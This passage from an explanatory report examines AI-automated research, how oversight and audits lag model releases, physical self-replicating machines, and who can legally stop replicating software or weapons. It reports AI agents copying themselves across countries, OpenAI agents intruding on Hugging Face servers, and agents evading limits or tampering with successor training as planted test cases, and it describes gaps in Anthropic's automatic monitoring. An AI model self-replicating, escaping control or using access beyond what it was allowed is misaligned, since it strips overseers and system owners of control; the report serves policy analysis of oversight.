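| Agents' success on OpenAI research tasks of four to eight hours | 13%, March 2026 | 35%, October 2026 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's rate of progress | 1 (the old rate), to October 2025 | 1.9 times the old rate, October 2026 | METR, in Diario Popular |

The figures on code are better evidence of how people at Anthropic work than of how fast they progress. By spring 2026, the typical engineer there was adding eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The estimate of a fourfold gain comes from a poll of 130 research staff, and Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

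The 26% figure uses a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. On this scale, "leads" means only that AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At the next and highest level, the AI would also find the problem and put the solution into use by itself. Anthropic says that Claude has not reached that level in any of the work the company measured.

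The biggest gains come from tasks with a fixed goal. In the training-code test, Claude achieved a 52-fold speed-up, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold one. The size of the gain depends, however, on how inefficient the code was to begin with. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that serves its models.

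Choosing what to do next is harder to measure. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and asked Claude what it would have done. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestions to the researcher's choices 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5's. But in 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Claude therefore looks useful as a second opinion but too unreliable to replace the researcher.

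### Two research projects without a fixed goal

Outsiders have tested research judgement more directly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for the model and additional credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed what the agents had written.

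The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers failed, scoring two and one out of six overall. The agents had started with ideas much like the original authors', then rejected them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and then never fundamentally changed direction. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of designing better experiments. More money probably wouldn't have helped, since both left over half of the model budget unspent.

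Anthropic had more success using agents to research whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The agents in the NeurIPS test had no score to measure their progress by.

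Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work. Kirgis and colleagues include Narayanan and Kapoor, who had already argued that AI is a normal technology. But the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the result doesn't depend on one model. It may be out of date, though, because both companies have since released stronger models.

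Researchers still disagree about how much poor judgement would slow self-improvement. Anthropic argues that major new ideas are rare and most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. If so, a few people choosing directions could keep a very large number of agents busy. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will accelerate mainly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. This uneven progress could still include dangerous skills such as finding security flaws, which is also easy to check because an attack either works or doesn't.

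### Whether Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed

In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling in its rate of progress. In November, however, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing 1.9 times as fast in October 2026 as it had been up to October 2025, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026). The statistical range was 1.5 to 2.8, and METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 possible after allowing for other uncertainties.

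METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, though it was unsure about that share. It found that growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. The index behind the estimate consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models improved overall. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make an ordinary year look fast.

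Even if the pace has doubled, that isn't yet evidence of a closed loop. Anthropic's researchers still used their models mainly as assistants. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish says METR concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself, but that development could accelerate further by default. A company that gives everyone a much better tool may speed up once and then continue at the new pace. The 1.9 figure is consistent with either a one-time speedup like this or acceleration that feeds on itself.

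Repeated measurements could show whether software is driving faster AI progress. If progress kept speeding up while the number of researchers and chips stayed the same, the acceleration would have to come from the software. AI companies keep hiring researchers and buying chips, so analysts would have to subtract the effect of both. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish the data needed to do this, including the growth of algorithmic efficiency, the split of research spending between people and computing, and the share of technical advances that AI produces.

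*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that current evidence is insufficient for measuring or forecasting automated research and comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. It also warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. Waiting for proof of a closed loop before strengthening oversight is therefore risky.

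### Six weeks for a model and sixteen for a review

Anthropic has recently finished a new model about every six weeks. Public releases are often further apart, but a model can start helping with research before anyone outside the company can use it. The table compares the six-week interval with how long different kinds of oversight take.

| Form of oversight | Time taken | New models in that time, at one every six weeks |
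|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automatic check on an agent's action | Usually seconds | None |
| METR's study of Anthropic's pace, from first access to publication | 12 weeks | 2 |
| METR's review of Anthropic's mid-July models, from the date of the models to publication | About 16 weeks | 2 or 3 |
| California's SB 53, from its introduction in January 2025 to taking effect | About a year | 9 |
| EU AI Act rules for general-purpose models, from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to enforcement | Over five years | 46 |

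In the spring, review again lagged behind the models Anthropic was using. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines a report that Anthropic issued in February, and it applies only to Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Anthropic's researchers were already using Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover, by March, and METR was still working on its response in late April.

A law can work for years without being rewritten for each new model if it requires every new model to pass a test that a regulator can update. Fixed numerical limits go out of date faster. California's training threshold, like the limits in MIRI's draft agreement, weakens as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, developers could match a model at the threshold with a tenth of the computation after about two years.

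Audits are under more pressure because their conclusions apply to particular models. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days, about as long as METR's latest study took, would give evaluators a realistic chance to finish before the next model depended on the one they were examining. Anthropic's current 14-day wait is too short for that unless the evaluators are already inside the company and have prepared their tests beforehand.

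### A test of whether oversight has fallen behind

Automatic checks are fast enough to keep up, but nobody outside the companies knows how much they miss. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. They made more than a billion decisions that month, and the automatic check blocked one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automatic review, and about 50 of those went to a person.

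Fifty may be enough, but only if the software reliably picks out the worst cases. The same doubt applies to code review. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck, and a version of Claude now reads every proposed change first. A retrospective test found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. That is a useful extra check, but a model may overlook the kinds of mistakes that another version of it makes.

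Outside evaluators could measure what oversight misses by planting test cases. Each month they might secretly add 200 records in which an agent evades its limits or tampers with its successor's training, making the cases subtler as the models improve. They would count how many reached a person and how long that took. If 180 reached someone in January but only 120 in June, while the agents' workload tripled, oversight would be falling behind.

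A second figure would show whether outside review was keeping up. Evaluators would measure the time from a model's first use in research to the publication of an independent review, then divide it by the time from that first use to the successor's. A ratio above 1 would mean the review came out after the successor was already in use. With a 16-week review and a new model every six weeks, Anthropic's ratio would be about 2.7, so outside oversight there is probably already too slow. The company could publish both figures without revealing how it trains its models, so its reason for redacting METR's evidence wouldn't apply.

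## Can physical machines build copies of themselves?

Palisade's agents could copy themselves in under an hour because they used computers that already existed. A physical replicator has to build the hardware for its copy, and no machine has yet done that from raw materials without human help. Engineers have built machines that make some of their own parts, robots that join ready-made parts, and factories where robots help build robots.

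### Why matter is harder to copy than software

Copying a physical machine is harder than copying a file, which a computer can do exactly and check in moments. A physical replicator has to find and refine materials, generate enough energy to work them, shape the parts accurately and assemble them in the right order. Small errors can also build up. If each machine tool were 10% less accurate than its parent, the errors would nearly double in seven generations. Toolmakers avoid this by checking their work against precise instruments, so a replicator would need to make those instruments too.

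*Are self replicating machines feasible* points out that a factory with 100% closure must make all its own components and all the tools that make them. This makes computer chips a problem. A chip may weigh less than a gram, but the newest machines for printing patterns on chips weigh around 150 tonnes each. A chip factory also needs extremely pure chemicals, clean air and many other specialised machines.

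Closure by mass makes a replicator look more complete than it is. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes Valenti Pineda, a Spanish automation engineer who led a volunteer project to design a lunar factory. He thought engineers could aim for 99% closure by weight with existing robotics, and then begin "the battle" over the remaining 1%.

Bearings and motors are also difficult to make. The balls in a bearing must be hard and almost perfectly round, and a motor usually needs magnets and finely wound, insulated wire. Designers can make this easier by accepting worse parts. The cores of Ellery's printed motors are plastic filled with iron particles, and he would replace chips with vacuum tubes, which need only materials such as nickel, tungsten and glass. In 2017 he had not yet printed any electronics, although a simple circuit of the kind he proposes had steered a small rover around obstacles.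 A computer made of vacuum tubes would be far bulkier and slower than a modern chip, so the factory might need much simpler software.

### What engineers have built so far

The best-known partial replicator is RepRap, a desktop 3D printer that the engineer Adrian Bowyer began developing at the University of Bath in 2005. It prints plastic parts for more RepRaps. Early versions could make about half of their own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. As Ellery notes, the printer can't make its metal parts, motors, electronics or energy source. A person has to buy the missing parts, which builders call "vitamins", and assemble the new printer. The design still spread widely because people wanted printers and were willing to do this.

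The robots in Columbia University's "robot metabolism" project, published in 2025, consist of identical bars called Truss Links, which have magnets at their ends and move by getting longer and shorter. The links can crawl together and join into larger robots. In one demonstration, a tetrahedral robot added a spare link as a walking stick and went downhill about two-thirds faster. These robots can grow and replace broken parts, but they don't make the links, each of which comes with its own motors, battery and electronics.

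*Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) found that earlier self-replicating robots had the same limitation and assembled their copies from prefabricated parts. Such a robot can replicate only where somebody keeps supplying it with parts nearly as complicated as itself.

Robot factories automate more of the copying, but they still depend on people and suppliers. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to build robots for decades, and parts of its plants can reportedly run for weeks unattended. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world produced about 570,000 robotic arms, 81,000 four-legged robots and 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Humanoid production was doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. RoboFab, a humanoid factory run by the American company Agility,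 was making 150 to 500 robots a year. Agility aims to raise that to 10,000, with a planned staff of 500 people.

Denain and Rivière also looked at which parts would run short first. A lone replicator would find bearings hard to make, but manufacturers on Earth produce tens of billions a year. The tightest limit is the supply of reducers, the precise gearboxes that turn a motor's fast spin into a slower, stronger movement. A typical humanoid needs six of one type, and the world makes about three million of those a year. Even if humanoid makers bought them all, they couldn't build more than 500,000 robots a year, about 30 times as many as in 2025.

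That limit can rise. Making reducers requires micrometre-level accuracy, but not the clean rooms that chipmaking needs. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could increase output 10 to 30 times by 2030. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China if funding were unlimited, and usually two years or more in the West.

### An economy that builds more of itself

A factory doesn't need full closure if other factories can supply what it lacks. The world economy already makes everything it uses, but it needs human workers to do so. If AI and robots could replace those workers, industry could expand by building more of itself, including more AI and robots.

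In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect an industrial explosion in three stages. AI systems would first direct human workers, then robots would take over the physical work and build more robot factories, and eventually the machinery would shrink to the molecular scale. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* lists several estimates, including theirs, that a fully automated economy could double in about a year.

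Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, has made the most detailed of these calculations. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, starts from American government tables that record what some 400 industries buy from one another. He then uses a method from von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. For a single industry that supplies all its own needs, the calculation is

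g = (1 − a)/k − d

where g is the growth rate, a is the share of output that goes on materials and energy, k is the value of the equipment measured in years of output, and d is the share of equipment that wears out each year. Suppose half the output goes on materials and energy, the equipment is worth 0.6 years of output, and 5% of it wears out annually. Then g is about 0.78 a year, and the doubling time, 0.69/g, is between ten and eleven months. Those inputs are only an illustration, but Binder's full calculation gives almost the same rate when factories run as hard as they could in an emergency.

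His results depend on how the economy runs. The last row of the table comes from *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, which lets the economy change its production methods to suit machines instead of people.

| Assumption | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| American production methods of 2017, everything reinvested | About a year |
| The same, allowing for construction delays | Well under two years |
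| Only half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels, at today's costs | Closer to two years |
| Production methods better suited to machines | Four to eight months |

These growth rates apply to an economy that already consists mostly of mines, factories and power plants. Today's economy would first have to shift toward these industries, and Binder expects its first doubling to take several years. Electricity generation alone would need about four years.

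The calculation also assumes that AI can do the work people do. Binder argues that a few exceptions wouldn't matter much. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short, because workers from the other tasks could move to it. This is reasonable for tasks most people can learn quickly, but less so for tasks that take years of training.

Chips raise a more serious objection. Some readers of *The AI industrial explosion part 1* doubted that chipmakers could double their output every year. Binder replied that chips make up too little of the economy's equipment to hold back its growth, but he conceded that his tables might hide a bottleneck inside a broader industry. That concession is important because a part that accounts for a tiny share of spending, like one that accounts for a tiny share of mass, can still stop production if nobody can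 make more of it.

Forecasts for the first few years are somewhat lower when they start from actual components. Binder expects robot production to reach tens of millions a year within a few years of AI that can do human work. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, production of 5–10 million humanoids a year would be plausible by the end of 2030, but more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. They mostly leave out robots building robots, which they expect to speed up production only after the first waves. In either case, people and existing suppliers would have to build the early factories.

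### Microscopic replicators

The last of Davidson and Hadshar's stages recalls an older fear. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler imagined a molecular machine that could copy itself every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, one machine would become more than 68 billion. With unlimited materials, the machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. People came to call this scenario "grey goo". A replicator that fed on plants and animals would have most of what it needed wherever there was life.

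Materials are always limited, and Freitas calculated in 2000 that heat would also limit replication. His *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* assumes that turning living matter into machines would take about 100 megajoules per kilogram, which the replicators would have to release as heat. If they worked slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C, they would need around 20 months to consume everything alive. Faster replicators would give off more heat and be easier to notice.

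Freitas concluded that careful monitoring could detect all the scenarios he examined early enough for people to respond. But they would need a response ready, since 20 months is a short time to invent one and deploy it worldwide.

By 2004 Drexler had come to think that nobody needed to build such machines. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, he and Chris Phoenix described a desktop factory containing many tiny machines fixed in place. The factory could make the parts for another factory, so production could still grow exponentially, but none of the tiny machines could work alone. Like RepRap, the factory would need things it couldn't make itself, in this case instructions from an outside computer and chemicals from a supplier.

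This makes an accident much less likely, because an engineer who wants cheap products has no reason to design a machine that can survive in the wild. It doesn't stop somebody who wants a weapon. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann (2017), in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, also worry more about deliberate abuse than accidents, and warn that current methods of monitoring weapons wouldn't detect the development of nanotechnology weapons. They judged the most advanced nanotechnology to be decades away and considered the other risks they examined more urgent.

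### What designers would send into space

The designer of a replicator for the Moon has to decide which parts to make there and which to bring from Earth. Freitas and Gilbreath's 1980 NASA study chose a seed factory of 100 tonnes partly because NASA could plausibly launch it, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. The figure therefore reflects what could be launched more than the total weight of a tested list of parts. Proving that the factory could make all its own parts would have required a full inventory, down to the screws and springs. The study argued instead that a fairly simple set of machines could probably make them.

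The study also considered letting people on Earth control the factory's work. The factory would then copy its machinery but still depend on information from outside, which would make it easier both to build and to stop.

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes starting with a smaller set of equipment, weighing 7.7 tonnes, that can't fully copy itself. It would make a cruder second generation out of poor alloys, and later generations would gradually improve. People on Earth would operate the robots by remote control at first. The equipment on the Moon would make 90% of its own electronics in the third generation and 100% in the sixth.

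The researchers modelled two versions of this plan:

- At the slower pace, people land a total of 12 tonnes on the Moon, and the industry grows to 156 tonnes in about 20 years.
- At full speed, with generations two years apart, they land 41 tonnes, and the industry reaches 40,000 tonnes.

Both depend heavily on how fast the machines can make parts. Roughly,

copying time = mass of the copy ÷ mass of parts made per year

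In Metzger and colleagues' assessment, the first set of machines has eight 3D printers. If each makes half a kilogram an hour and runs 70% of the time, they produce about 24.5 tonnes a year. The second generation has to be 2.5 times as heavy as the first because its alloys are weak, so a copy weighs about 19 tonnes and takes a little over nine months. But commercial printers of the time made only 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour. At 0.10 kilograms an hour, the same copy would take nearly four years, and Metzger and colleagues say a generation could take as long as ten years. They suggest printing moulds and casting most of the parts, which should be much faster. They call their assessment very rough, and it leaves out the cost of developing the machines.

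Electronics account for only about 5% of the mass of the first set. But in the model, if the lunar industry never made its own electronics, the mass launched from Earth would have to grow exponentially along with the industry.

Borgue and Hein's much smaller probe would mine asteroids and print metal parts to copy 47 of its 70 kilograms. The first probe would carry the other 23 kilograms from Earth, including computers, sensors, radios and solar cells. That is a closure of 67%, which they round to 70%. Even 67% seems too high, because they count all the mining and printing equipment as copied, although their list of parts to bring from Earth includes that equipment's circuits, power cables and the electrical parts of its actuators.

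The probe mostly copies its own replication equipment. Without that equipment, a probe would weigh 25 kilograms, so a copy that needs 23 kilograms from Earth saves only two. The equipment adds 45 kilograms to the first probe, which would take 22 or 23 copies to recover at two kilograms each. But Borgue and Hein put the break-even point at about 17 copies, and say it would fall to seven at 75% closure and four at 90%. Parts for 17 copies would add nearly 400 kilograms to the first launch.

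In 2020 they thought such a probe could be ready within ten years. They don't estimate how long the probe would take to make a copy, and they acknowledge leaving out much of the detail of how it would do so.

### Ten years of growth from a 100-tonne seed

Suppose a 100-tonne lunar factory doubles in mass every year, which is roughly the pace the NASA team had in mind. After ten years it weighs 100 × 2¹⁰ = 102,400 tonnes, of which 102,300 are new. The parts it has to import are

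imports = (1 − closure) × new mass

A factory with equipment like Metzger's that made everything except its electronics would have a closure of about 95%. The table shows the effect of slightly higher and lower closure, using the launch prices from the earlier comparison with Ellery's factories.

| Closure | Imports over ten years | Imports in the tenth year | Launch cost at $80,000 per kg | Launch cost at $1,600 per kg |
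|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,200 tonnes | 5,100 tonnes | $820 billion | $16 billion |
| 96% | 4,100 tonnes | 2,000 tonnes | $330 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 99% | 1,000 tonnes | 510 tonnes | $82 billion | $1.6 billion |

At 96% closure, the factory needs only four tonnes of parts in its first year, so its owners would see little sign of the coming supply problem in its early growth. Suppose rockets can deliver at most 100 tonnes of parts a year, enough for 2,500 tonnes of new machinery, and the factory has no stockpile. The factory doubles on schedule for five years and reaches 3,200 tonnes, but after that it can add only 2,500 tonnes a year. After ten years it weighs 15,700 tonnes instead of 102,400.

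The supplier can therefore control how fast the factory grows. If deliveries stop, the factory stops growing once any stored parts run out, although the existing machines keep working until they break down. On Earth, the makers of chips and reducers would have similar power over a robot industry, unless that industry could stockpile parts or find other suppliers. Some designers would deliberately keep such a dependence, as Ellery would with salt.

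Higher closure weakens this control. At 99%, the same 100 tonnes of parts would support 10,000 tonnes of new machinery a year. Owners will want to save on imports, and Metzger and colleagues plan to reach 100% by the sixth generation. From then on, nobody on Earth could stop the industry's growth by withholding parts.

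## Who has the authority to stop a replicating machine?

A company that supplies chips to a lunar factory could stop the factory's growth by ending deliveries, but only a government with legal power over the company could order it to do so. States can generally use their police and courts only on their own territory, so officials trying to stop a replicator that has crossed a border usually need the other state's consent to follow it.

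### A program with copies in four countries

Palisade's demonstration put copies of one model on machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Suppose a criminal released a similar program that kept a few hundred copies running in each of those countries.

The owners of the computers a replicating machine runs on could act first. Without going to court, a hosting company can close a customer's account under its own contract, and the owner of a hijacked computer can wipe it. Hugging Face ended the intrusion in July by cutting OpenAI's agents off from its own servers.

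Police become important when owners don't know about a copy or won't remove it. Most of their experience comes from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that take orders from an operator. A takedown usually goes like this:

1. Investigators find the servers or internet addresses that send the orders.
2. A court lets them seize the servers or redirect the addresses to machines the police control.
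3. The infected computers now contact the police, who can see where the infections are and block new orders.
4. If the malicious software has a delete command, a court may let the police send it to computers in that court's country.

Since December 2016, a single American judge has been able to authorise remote searches of damaged computers in five or more judicial districts. Before that, investigators generally needed a warrant in each district. An American warrant still gives the FBI no authority over copies of a self-replicating program on computers in other countries.

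### How police removed the PlugX worm

One variant of PlugX, a type of spyware, spread by itself on USB sticks. Its operators seem to have abandoned it, but the copies kept running and checking for commands.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Sekoia, a French security company, took over an internet address that the copies contacted |
| April 2024 | Sekoia reported contacts from about 2.5 million different addresses in six months, and offered to help governments delete copies on their own territory |
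| July 2024 | A French-led operation began deleting copies, mostly in France but also in Malta, Portugal, Croatia, Slovakia and Austria |
| August 2024 | The FBI obtained the first of nine warrants to delete copies from American computers |
| January 2025 | The last warrant expired, after the FBI had removed the worm from about 4,258 American computers and networks |

The defenders had favourable conditions, since every copy of the worm contacted an address they controlled and had a built-in delete command, and nobody was fighting back. The first deletions still came ten months after they took control of the address, partly because each government had to decide whether it could lawfully run a command on other people's computers. An infected USB stick could also reinfect a machine that the police had cleaned.

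A takedown is less likely to last if the operators are still active. Police from eight countries took over the Emotet botnet in January 2021 and had it delete itself that April, but a new version was spreading by November.

A replicator that runs without outside commands would be even harder to stop, because there would be no command address to seize. Police would have to find the copies one by one, or persuade software companies and hosts to close off whatever the program was using to spread.

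### What the cybercrime treaties add

The Budapest Convention of 2001, which about 80 countries have joined, deals with evidence and suspects in other countries. Its members must make it a crime to break into computers or damage data, and must give their own police the power to search computers and remove data from them. Each member runs a 24-hour contact point and can ask another member to preserve data before someone deletes it. In the example, American investigators could use the convention to ask Canada and Finland for help. India has long declined to join, so the investigators would have to use a bilateral treaty or ordinary diplomacy there.

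The convention doesn't let one country's police delete a program in another. It allows some access to data across borders, for instance when the person entitled to disclose the data consents, but removing the program is still up to the country where the computer is located.

The newer UN Convention against Cybercrime could bring in more countries. It covers similar crimes and also provides for extradition and shared evidence. By October 2026, 95 countries had signed it, according to a Russian official quoted in Sputnik Việt Nam's *95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng* (2026), but signing doesn't bind a country to the whole treaty. The convention takes effect 90 days after 40 countries have ratified it, according to VietnamPlus' *Hanoi Convention puts Vietnam at forefront of cybercrime fight*. Vietnam was only the third to ratify it, in April, according to SGGP's *Vietnam deposits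 instrument of ratification for UN Convention against Cybercrime*. In late November, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) described the convention as still untested.

Some governments already want to add to the convention. China has proposed making it a crime to deliberately spread false information with AI, and making technical and payment companies potentially liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services. Russia has proposed a longer list of additions, including the criminal use of AI. Anjum and Abdalla reply that the convention is neutral about technology, so using AI to commit a crime doesn't make it a new kind of crime. Britain would first ask whether the convention is insufficient, and then whether other international agreements leave a real gap.

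The case of a criminal who releases a program to break into computers doesn't pass Britain's test, because both conventions already cover the break-ins. The case of a developer whose agent escaped through carelessness might pass, because the core offences in both conventions require intent and so probably wouldn't cover it. So might the case of a self-funding agent that rented its servers honestly and copied itself there, because that might not be an offence. If it isn't, police would have no crime to investigate and might have no basis for a warrant, unless one of the new AI laws supplied it. None of the new offences that Anjum and Abdalla describe is about self-copying software, though China's proposal could affect the companies that host it.

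### The country that acts last

International law also places a duty on the country where the copies are running. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in its waters. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships. It said a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

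Under this duty, a government that learns that copies of the program are attacking computers abroad would have to take reasonable steps against them. It wouldn't have to succeed, or to search every computer in advance. But governments disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. UN member states endorsed a version of it in 2015, but only as a voluntary norm. Finland considers the duty binding, while the United States has said that it hasn't seen enough state practice to establish such a rule.

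The 2015 norm is also hard to apply to replicators because it covers "internationally wrongful acts", which are normally acts of states, and a program that nobody directs isn't acting for any state. The Tallinn Manual, an unofficial guide by legal experts, instead bases the duty on how serious the harm to other states is, so the duty could cover an ownerless replicator that did serious enough harm.

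The slowest country's response time can determine whether an outbreak continues in every country. Suppose the program doubles every five days without interference, and each new copy is equally likely to land in any of the four countries. Three of them remove a copy after two days on average, and the fourth after 30. By the formula used earlier for household devices, R is about 0.28 in each fast country and 4.1 in the slow one. The average is 1.2, so the outbreak keeps growing even though three-quarters of new copies land in the fast countries. If the slow country took 20 days, the average R would be 0.9 and the outbreak would eventually die out in all four.

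Other governments have few lawful options if the slow country refuses to act. They can block its traffic at their own borders, impose sanctions, or ask the UN Security Council to intervene. A state might also delete the copies remotely and plead necessity, a defence in international law for acts that are the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. That defence is narrow, and the country where the copies were running may regard the deletion as simply a break-in by a foreign government.

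### The US–China incident channel

A warning can help a willing government act sooner. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a separate dialogue about risks and benefits, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that American officials raised runaway AI at talks in Switzerland in 2024, but the Chinese delegation treated it as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls. Later that year, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Shared alarm about Anthropic's Mythos model revived the idea of an emergency channel between them in May 2026.

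The American and Chinese governments still use different words for what the channel covers. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American announcement as referring to "SI incidents", meaning super intelligence, and the Chinese one as referring to "AI incidents". This may not matter in practice, since Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The missing details matter more. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no starting date, and that the governments had not specified which incidents would justify using the channel or what information they would share.

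An escaped replicator would be an obvious reason to use the AI incident channel that the US and China are planning. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one trigger could be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. He adds that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling each other. OpenAI needed weeks to understand what its agents were doing in July, so even with a perfect hotline, there would have been nothing to report until then.

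On 11 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the AI dialogue between the US and China had begun. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The direct alert channel between them was still under development, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

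The channel is useful because it could save time, though it gives neither country any power over the other's computers. In the four-country example, a warning that reached the slow country ten days earlier would bring R below 1 if officials there acted on it.

### Factories on land and machines at sea

Authority is much clearer on the ground. A self-copying factory stands in some country, whose police, safety inspectors and courts can order the owner to stop it. If the owner refuses, they can enter the site and cut the power. They don't need a special law about replicators if the factory is polluting a river or has spread onto a neighbour's land.

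If the harm crosses a border, the neighbouring country has to rely on diplomacy or an international tribunal. The best-known precedent concerns a smelter at Trail, in Canada, whose fumes damaged farms and forests in the state of Washington. The American government took up the complaint in 1927, and a tribunal that the two countries had agreed to create gave its final decision in 1941. It held Canada responsible and imposed controls on the smelter. A country harmed by a neighbour's replicating machines would have a sound claim, but a lawsuit would be a poor way to stop them, because an industry that doubled every year would grow about 16,000-fold in 14 years.

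On the high seas, a ship is normally under the jurisdiction of the country whose flag it flies. A machine that built copies of itself at sea would have no flag unless a country gave it one. Warships may board a ship without nationality, but the law is less clear about whether a floating factory counts as a ship and whether a warship could destroy it after boarding.

The gap in authority is bigger for military machines. A state has full authority over its own weapons, but it has reasons to keep them running and to refuse inspection. An enemy may lawfully attack the weapons in wartime, but other countries have no general right to switch them off, even if they expect them to get out of control.

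### What the autonomous weapons talks decided

The main negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. LAWS can identify, select and attack a target without human involvement.

A group of government experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to work out what an agreement might contain, and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. But at a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate complained that a few countries had demanded major changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of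 human control.

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended before dawn on the 21st. The parties agreed to spend two years developing an "instrument" on autonomous weapons, but did not agree to make it legally binding. The experts will recommend whether it should be, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

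All 128 parties to the convention have to agree, so any one of them can block a treaty. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officers want states to be ready to negotiate outside it. Campaigners against landmines took this route in the 1990s and got a ban, although the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A ban on replicating weapons would have the same weakness if the countries most able to build them stayed out.

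### Self-learning and self-copying in the drafts

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, covers weapons that change themselves. Under one clause, states should ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" change its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The word "significantly" leaves room for small changes, which could add up. Another clause calls for a legal review when changes to a weapon significantly affect how it finds and attacks targets. Given Austria's account of the final week, the December wording may differ from what the governments endorsed in September.

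The December draft doesn't mention self-copying, but several of its provisions would affect a weapon that could do it:

- It prohibits using a weapon if its effects can't be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires. A weapon that copied itself without any limit would almost certainly fail that test.
- It says people should be able to deactivate a weapon in time, or that the weapon should be able to destroy or disable itself. Deactivating one machine doesn't help much if its copies are still running.
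- It recommends limits on where and for how long a weapon operates, and on how many attacks it makes by itself. If a machine limited to ten attacks built three copies with the same limit, the group could make 40. The draft doesn't settle whether the limit applies to each machine or to the whole group.

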